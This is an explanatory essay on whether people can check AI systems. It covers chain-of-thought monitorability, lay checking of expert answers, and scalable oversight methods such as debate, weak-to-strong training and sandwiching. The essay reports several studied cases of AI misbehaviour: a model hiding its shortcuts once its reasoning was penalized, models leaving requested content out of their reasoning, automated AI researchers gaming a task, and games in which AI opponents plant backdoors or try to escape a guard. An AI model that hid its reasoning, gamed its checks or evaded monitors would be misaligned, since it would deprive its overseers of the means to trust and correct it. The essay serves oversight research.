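Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a check. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

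Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, though someone who counted only the open mentions would have thought the model was improving. If actual shortcuts rose by the same amount, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The penalized run was not part of any model that Google released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

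Other companies have made the same mistake, though not always with such clear effects. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI investigated similar accidents of its own and concluded that they probably had no substantial effect. Avoiding such accidents may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in experiments that penalizing something only in the model's final output also made it less common in the reasoning.

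AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One is that models need to write out their reasoning, where a monitor can read it, to solve hard problems. Without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the models tested.

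AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

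As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. But newer models don't always have more control. Cheng notes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models' written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but the results suggest that monitoring will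 get harder as models improve.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their outputs. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces an observer's uncertainty about the output. Monitoring improved in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and in models without that problem. But reasoning that perfectly predicts a false answer would also score well, so the method helps an observer predict what a model will do more than it helps a novice learn whether the model is right.

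### Checks that work on a hostile source

A formal proof is just as reliable when its source is dishonest, as long as people other than the source vet the formal statement and run the checkers.

Secretly randomized tests, such as the color-blind man's, can also work against a hostile source. A novice can apply the same idea to ordinary answers by collecting them before drawing lots to decide which to verify. The source can't know in advance which answers will be checked, so the novice can use the calculation for a source that recognizes no checks.

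Checking a random sample works only if the novice can draw from all the source's answers and someone can verify the ones drawn. If the source can tell which claims nobody will ever be able to verify, it can mislead people about those and be truthful about everything else. A random sample can also miss a single crucial falsehood.

The other checks depend more on the source's motives or on the help of someone else:

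| Check | What happens if the source wants to mislead |
|---|---|
| Track record on recognizable tests | The source can answer truthfully only when it expects a check |
| Fluent arguments | The source can argue just as fluently for a false answer |
| Consistency | A careful liar can tell a consistent story |
| Agreement among copies | The copies had the same training, so they may mislead in the same way |
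| Debate | The opponent must want to expose the source, and the judge must resist tricks that exploit human biases |
| Written reasoning | The source may leave out the part that matters |

Experiments can also reliably check a hostile source's claims, as long as someone else runs them and the source can't affect the results. But the laboratory that tried clonazepam on Jorie Kraus's skin cells could test only the effects it knew to look for, and a hostile source might have recommended a drug whose harm appeared years later.

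## Is checking better than simply deferring?

A novice who knows that a source is usually right can accept its answers without checking them. This saves effort and avoids the risk of rejecting a good answer because of a bad check. Whether checking is better depends on how well the novice can check, and some philosophers doubt that novices are any good at it.

### Levy's case against the novice as judge

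Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence really do separate reliable experts from unreliable ones. Levy's objection is that using them properly in a live dispute takes the expertise novices lack:

- **Arguments.** Industry spokespeople can prepare smooth rebuttals to climate scientists. A trained debater will outshine any real expert who isn't also good at debating.
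- **Agreement.** Anyone can find out that most climate scientists agree, but contrarians reply that this is groupthink. Some dependence is normal in science, since a biologist may rely on evolutionary theory without being an expert on it. Only someone who knows the field can say how much is too much.
- **Credentials.** In long disputes, both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about established science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.
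- **Interests.** Skeptics point out that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige. A novice can't easily judge whether this distorts research as much as industry money does.
- **Track record.** If new brake pads work, the mechanic knows how to fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. In harder cases, experts disagree even about the past. They still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates.

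Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions in someone else's field, such as when a specialist in the evolution of viruses decides whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Trespassers are often wrong despite their expertise. Levy argues that novices who decide between two experts are doing the same thing with less training, so they have little reason to trust the result.

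Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria all the time, but thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor at one of them, while someone who trusts the institutions climate skeptics have set up can check credentials just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. On this view the criteria can't create trust, because they help only people who already trust the right institutions. Levy would rather make reliable sources easier to recognize, much as trade associations and stock exchanges once helped strangers do business with each other.

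### More hopeful views

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, thinks a high school education and a web search are enough for laypeople to assess scientific testimony. She thinks citizens should ask whether people who make scientific claims are experts, whether they are honest and whether they respond to criticism. She ranks expertise from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field. She says citizens should also check whether the trustworthy experts agree, and suspend judgment if they don't. On climate change, a web search in 2011 quickly led to a survey of published papers in which 75% accepted that humans were causing it, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

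Anderson's test for responsiveness needs the least knowledge. In her example, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils between one species and another. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A reader who knows no paleontology can see that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist.

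Johnny Brennan argued in 2020 that novices would find Anderson's criteria much harder to use than she expects. Those who already hold a wrong opinion need the criteria most and are the least likely to apply them correctly. Brennan suggested that novices should also assess their own reliability as judges, but he was only cautiously optimistic about this. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan considers Happer a trespasser and asks how a novice could know that. Levy thinks the case is even harder because climate science uses a lot of physics.

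Levy is convincing about long public disputes. If checking credentials exposes 90 out of 100 unreliable sources, the ten that remain all have good credentials, so checking credentials again won't expose them. Levy makes the same point about track records: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now." Anderson's test has this limit too. If the denier had falsely replied that two of the fossil animals were reptiles, a reader couldn't have dismissed the reply just for ignoring the evidence.

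The argument is weaker for a new source that nobody has tested. A user who tries out a new AI model on questions with known answers may find that it fails half of them. The color-blind man who tests his friend with two balls needs to trust only his own memory of whether he switched them, not any institution. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated communities using a large set of real people's probability judgments. The simulated agents began without knowing who was an expert, but learned to defer to the better judges by gradually giving more weight to peers who outperformed them. They learned faster when they shared information about reputations. This works only if people can see who did better. Levy's conclusion therefore seems right where the results are in dispute, but too strong where a novice can observe them.

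### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

A novice who has found a reliable source still has to decide what to do with their own opinions. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace the novice's own reasons. The main argument for it is based on track records. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes/no questions and a patient about 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right 86% of the time, so a patient who sometimes follows her own opinion instead will do worse on average than one who never does.

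According to the total-evidence view, the doctor's judgment is a strong reason that the patient should weigh together with her own reasons. Lange prefers this view for AI systems because preemption has three drawbacks. The authority may not know everything the user knows. People who have learned to trust a bad authority would never find out that it is bad. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained AI diagnosis no longer has reasons she understands for the diagnosis. Lange thinks AI makes all three drawbacks worse, partly because a system with very good results can seem infallible.

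Lange's rule still amounts mostly to deference. Users should defer to a system that has proved reliable unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

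In practice the two views usually lead to the same answer. The odds that the doctor's answer is right are 9 to 1. The patient's contrary opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), which lowers the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. A patient who weighs everything still accepts the doctor's answer, though less confidently. To reject that answer, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9. An allergy that the doctor had overlooked might be enough, but the patient would do better to mention it than to overrule the doctor. Lange similarly suggests giving an AI system the new information and asking again.

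People who weigh all the evidence correctly do at least as well on average as they would by simply deferring to the source, but those who overrate their own reasons can do much worse.

### How good does a checker have to be?

Suppose a source answers questions that have two possible answers and is right with probability a. A checker rejects a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones, and takes the other answer each time. The checker's accuracy is then

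a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

This is higher than a only if the errors corrected outnumber the errors introduced, so (1 − a)w must be greater than ar. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)r gives

w / r > a / (1 − a).

| Accuracy of the source | How many times as likely the checker must be to reject a wrong answer as a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

For example, a checker who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has a ratio of 6. With a source that is right 75% of the time, this checker judges 82.5% of answers correctly. With a source that is right 95% of the time, the same checker judges 88.5% correctly and would have done better to accept everything. So checking can become worse than deferring just because the source has improved.

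The required ratio is usually higher when there are more than two possible answers. If there are four, a checker who rejects a wrong answer and then guesses among the others is right a third of the time. For a source that is 75% accurate, this raises the required ratio from 3 to 9.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, online workers judged ChatGPT's explanations of true and false claims. They were about 2.7 times as likely to reject ChatGPT's verdict when it was wrong as when it was right, but they needed a ratio of about 3.5 for checking to be better than simply deferring.

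### What happened when people checked

An early experiment was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Some questions came from exams in many subjects. Others were about a 5,000-word story, and people had only five minutes to answer each.

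| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The results come from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which novices normally can't do.

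Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong answers, and the difference was larger in a second dataset. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

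By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options gets 57% right, as these people did on their own. If they accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 66% of those questions, they reach 80% without checking anything. The actual figure was 75%, perhaps because the model was weaker on questions that people found hard. The reanalysis doesn't prove that long conversations do harm, since people probably asked more about harder questions. On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy, so something else may explain the gain there.

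Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge. In their Study 1, each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

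Talking with the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers. They overturned 72 of its 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%. To end at 71% overall, they must have failed to accept about 18% of its right ones. They therefore rejected wrong answers at about 2.1 times the rate of right ones. They needed to do so at 3 times the rate to match the model's accuracy, because it gave three right answers for every wrong one.

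Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people checked. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong when the researchers asked it. In 40, people noticed contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. The other 12 included slips. For example, four people apparently gave the opposite of the answer they meant.

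Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. Reading both sides seems to have made people less willing to follow the model. It also made their probability estimates less accurate by the Brier score, probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

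In Study 2, people had more time and access to the internet. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They were right 74% of the time. Those who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, but experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions useful.

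People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and confirming one of these may have made people more confident in the conclusion. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to about a third of the participants, did not prevent this.

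### Are people and AI better together?

Older research had similar results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Together they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but they did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect either way.

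More recent results are mixed. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. They gained 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and beat the model's own score of 71%. They still gained 16 points with a small Llama model that scored 39% alone, and improved on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself.

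The same method gave a very different result for an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation explains the difference. But Recchia and colleagues' first participants also had conversations and still did worse than the model. They did barely better than a coin toss at first, whereas people can work out many math and physics problems once someone reminds them of the method. Conversation may help mainly when people can do part of the work themselves.

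In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured the most that people could add to an AI model's accuracy. They compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on tasks such as fact-checking, graduate-level science and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority view of a few people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always knowing whom to believe would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The best rule for choosing by confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

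Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. This helped people accept right answers much more than it helped them catch wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Other teams did better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave people only the AI's least confident fact-checking judgments, along with relevant evidence. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. The assistance stopped helping once people had practiced, and some forms of it became harmful. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI models answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI and just over a third for people alone. People's answers differed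 from both AI answers only 7.7% of the time. They improved most often by replacing their own wrong guess with an AI's right answer.

People can also be good at catching errors when the task is to check a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers assessed court cases in which one side had not responded to the lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or reviewers without it, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

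These studies suggest that people improve on an AI's answers when they have information it lacks, can work out part of the answer themselves or can compare its claims with evidence in front of them. A complete novice often has none of these advantages. Most of the models in these studies are also much weaker than today's best, whose answers would be harder to improve on.

### When checking is worthwhile anyway

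The a / (1 − a) condition applies when someone must choose between two answers and cares only about being right as often as possible. In other situations, a much weaker checker can be useful.

Sometimes a novice can withhold judgment instead of taking the other answer. If the novice rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, the accepted answers are more accurate than the source's answers overall, so the required ratio falls to 1, however good the source is. In Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, people accepted about 593 of the model's 768 answers, and 80% of those were right. Setting the rest aside would have left them with fewer answers than deferring, but more reliable ones.

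Doing the research before seeing the source's answer could help even more. In Study 2, ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Suppose a novice with that accuracy then compares answers with GPT-4, and their errors are independent. They would agree on about 61% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. When they disagreed, GPT-4 would be right only 53% of the time. Choosing between their answers would hardly raise overall accuracy, but the novice would know which questions still needed an expert.

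Checking can also pay off when errors are rare but costly. If accepting a wrong answer does C times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes

w / r > a / ((1 − a) × C).

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 drug doses, 95% of them are right, and following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as delaying a right one. The required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, so the checker who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 6, is now useful. If delaying a right dose does 1 unit of harm, the 50 wrong doses cause 500 units without checks. With checks, 20 wrong doses get through and 95 right ones are delayed, for a total of 295 units. Checking raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 115, but most of them are delays, which do less harm.

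Lange adds that doctors who always defer to an AI system may lose the skill to notice when it fails, which gives experts a longer-term reason to keep checking. This could justify some checks that have no immediate benefit.

Finally, checking can help a novice choose between sources, even if the novice isn't good enough to correct the better one. The same checker would reject about 22.5% of the answers from a source that is right 75% of the time, and 12.5% from one that is right 95% of the time. After 1,000 answers from each, it would be obvious which source is better. The checker should then usually defer to that source, because overruling it would lower accuracy.

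This works only if the two sources are about equally good at fooling the checker. Suppose the weaker source is so persuasive that the checker rejects only 15% of its wrong answers, while also rejecting 10% of its right ones. The checker would then reject about 11% of that source's answers overall, fewer than it rejects from the better source, and would choose the weaker source.

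## Is scalable oversight the same problem?

Scalable oversight and the novice/expert problem both start with someone who knows less than the source they are checking, but the checks serve different purposes. A novice who finds that a source is unreliable can look for a better one. A developer can also retrain the source, so a check can help improve it as well as show whether to rely on it.

### From too little time to too little knowledge

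*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, presents scalable oversight as a problem of limited time. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. Someone who inspected an office for a few hours could judge the robot's work well, but nobody can do that for every training example. Developers therefore need quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug.

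Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considered tasks too large for one person to judge directly, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a huge computer network. In 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform their supervisors. Those supervisors would be in much the same position as Goldman's novice.

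Time is still a constraint. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts. An expert who has a day to approve a million lines of code has to rely on indirect checks too.

### Three ways to train a stronger system

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies better assistants in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands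 of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program took the person's place, so the experiment doesn't show that people can divide up real problems this way. Ought's experiment with movie reviews, in which judges lost important context, suggests that dividing up real problems can be difficult.

Recursive reward modeling gives a person AI assistants to help evaluate another AI system's work. In an example from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, a developer wants to train a system to write a fantasy novel but can't read every draft. Other AI models summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, and a person uses their reports to score the draft. People train these assistants the same way, on narrower tasks. Someone has to make sure the assistants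 cover everything that matters, because training may make the novel worse in any respect that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger ones in the systems they help train.

Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as it is. A weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only have to bring it out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

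(s − w) / (c − w).

Here w is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, s is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and c is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between w and c. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. Encouraging it to make confident predictions raised this share to nearly 80%. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

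A student model may be able to surpass its teacher because each knows things the other doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores this explanation for how a model with 60% accuracy could learn from one with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. The method may work less well with superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had learned from text in which people showed human-level skill, and that knowledge no person has written down may be harder to bring out. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found that a weak model helped more when it was closer in size to the strong one.

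Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a much better result on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in math but only 47% in coding.

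The result did not carry over to a larger model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method produced a gain of half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Some of the automated researchers also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They could measure progress only because the test questions had known answers, which developers won't have when the questions are beyond human knowledge.

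### Goldman's evidence and its technical counterparts

The pairings in this table are an interpretation, since Goldman was writing about human experts.

| Goldman's evidence | Technical counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | Debate between AI systems; critiques by another model | Close, though developers can also train the debaters and set their rules |
| Agreement among experts | Comparing answers from several models | Loose, because models share so many mistakes |
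| Ratings by meta-experts, and credentials | Trusted AI models that help to evaluate stronger ones | Loose, because the trusted model usually knows less than the one it evaluates |
| Interests and biases | No standard method; the nearest is to study what training rewarded | Missing |
| Track record | Tests with known answers | Close for checkable questions, missing for the rest |

Goldman's list includes the source's interests, which probably have no counterpart in scalable oversight because researchers there often assume that the source may mislead and look for methods that work anyway. The list has nothing like weak-to-strong training, because laypeople can't retrain the experts they consult.

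### When a check changes the source

In training, the result of a check becomes a reward, so it affects what the source does next, whereas testing a witness's eyesight doesn't change how well the witness sees. This can make the check nearly useless as evidence. Suppose no dirt is visible in 90% of clean offices and 30% of dirty ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After developers have rewarded a cleaning robot for offices with no visible dirt, the figures might be 99% and 95%, a ratio barely above 1. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a real case in which a system learned to play an Atari game from a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the system's actual game score collapsed.

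Rewards can also make a check more powerful. Suppose hiding a mess saves the robot effort worth 1 point, and it loses 20 points if caught. If an inspector lifts the rug in a random 10% of offices, hiding a mess loses the robot 2 points on average, more than the 1 it saves, so training favors cleaning up. The inspector has no direct evidence about the other 90% of offices, but those should get cleaner too, unless the robot can tell where the inspector will look. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly suggests that reliable checks, even rare ones, may encourage a system to be transparent.

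### Training signals and justified beliefs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe scalable oversight as the problem of providing accurate supervision for training. Goldman asks when a novice is justified in believing someone. Accurate supervision and justified belief can each occur without the other.

Labels from a GPT-2-level model were a useful training signal for GPT-4, although nobody would have been justified in believing a particular label just because the weak model gave it. Conversely, ten years of growth figures may give a government good reason to believe that an adviser on economic policy was right, but Christiano and colleagues point out that feedback this slow is of little use for training.

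Lechner and colleagues make a related distinction between training a model to give right answers and checking that a trained model gives them. They think research on debate has mostly dealt with checking. A theorem may show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but a model still has to find that strategy during training.

The two aims also differ in which mistakes are harmful. Elasky and colleagues explain that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A developer can therefore tolerate an overcautious judge, but a patient who rejects a correct diagnosis may go without treatment.

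Zhang and colleagues point out that certain formal analyses of scalable oversight, including some work on debate, define the correct answer by human judgments. Goldman's expert, by contrast, can be right about a disease even if every novice disagrees. The assumption makes more sense when the question is what people want, such as whether a summary is useful to its reader. The reader isn't a novice about that, though they may still need an expert to check whether the summary is accurate.

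### Guarantees and fallible signs

Theorems about debate and interactive proofs can quantify the risk of accepting a false claim, which Goldman's evidence rarely does. But the figure holds only if the theorem's assumptions do. Suppose a method accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time if its assumptions hold, and a user is 80% sure that they do. If the assumptions fail, the method might accept every false claim. The user's upper limit on the risk is then 24% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%), and 20 of those 24 percentage points come from doubt about the assumptions.

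Experiments can reduce this doubt, but there are still too few of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents safer, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against recursive reward modeling and other methods for agents in commercial use.

### Sandwiching

To find out whether an oversight method works, someone has to know the right answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts:

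1. Researchers choose a task that the model could do better than most people but not as well as experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from experts or from anything experts have written.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
4. Experts score the result.

For example, people with no medical training might try to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading medical literature. Doctors would then judge the advice, so researchers could find out how often the non-experts' confidence was justified.

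Bowman and colleagues used a simpler version in which people could talk with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants invented their own indirect checks. Some asked about each answer option in a separate conversation and looked for contradictions. Others asked for quotations they could find in the story. These checks helped, but participants still could not reliably tell when they had succeeded. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

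Sandwiching can't show whether a method still works once no expert can score the answers. Non-experts who learn to supervise a chatbot that knows less than doctors do may still fail with one that knows more, because it may make kinds of mistakes that no doctor would recognize. Researchers would have to assume that success carries over, as a novice does with any claim they can't check. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether methods keep working as problems get harder and models improve, which would provide some evidence about tasks just beyond experts' reach.

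### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had AI models play four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, using scores from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The chance that the lower-rated side wins a contest is

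1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)),

so a model rated 400 points below another should win about 9% of such votes. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the guard's.

| Game | The guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
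| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. The rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger. More hopefully, on most of the question sets tested, better judges did better at judging debates, while better debaters were hardly any harder to judge.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Such a chain works only if every step does. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first guard, but guarding is the easier role, so that a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. With equal steps, the formula gives:

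| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Each smaller step is safer, but a longer chain has more chances to fail. If the guard had no advantage, a single step would be best, and it would succeed only about 1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for their four games from curves fitted to single contests, and did not test whole chains. They also told the models to deceive, and deception that a model learns in training may be different. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and the models are now old. But the estimates give no reason to expect that a method that works across a small gap will work across a large one.

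### Are AI companies using these methods?

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was "no documented case" of leading AI companies using such protocols in production. A theoretical paper by Lechner and colleagues, from November, reports no use in production either. Companies publish only part of their training methods, so some may use such protocols privately. Whether companies use them also depends on what counts as a protocol. Elasky and colleagues note that developers commonly train models on ratings from other AI models, but a single model's rating lacks the safeguards of a debate.

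Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people who build AI systems. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and how it behaves in operation, and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, which the whole industry understands poorly. If they fail, work on that part stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem.

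The proposal responds to a change in how researchers work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Researchers who approve work they don't understand become novices about their own systems. Like the inspections of the robot's offices, the audits could also affect work that nobody audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked a machine's output more carefully. But an audit can't restore understanding of work that is too difficult for anyone at the company.

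### What each field could borrow

Philosophers could use sandwiching to test some of their disagreements, such as the one between Anderson and Levy over how well laypeople can judge scientific testimony. Researchers could take disputes that specialists have since settled, give the credentials, arguments and track records available at the time to laypeople who don't know the outcomes, and count how often they choose the right side. Levy could still object that settled disputes are easier to judge than unsettled ones, but the experiment would at least show which kinds of evidence help.

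Philosophers could also borrow the two error rates that Zhang and colleagues require for each check: how often a false claim passes and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. For credentials, they would estimate how often unreliable experts have good ones and how often laypeople misjudge which ones are good. Goldman and Levy could then disagree about particular numbers.

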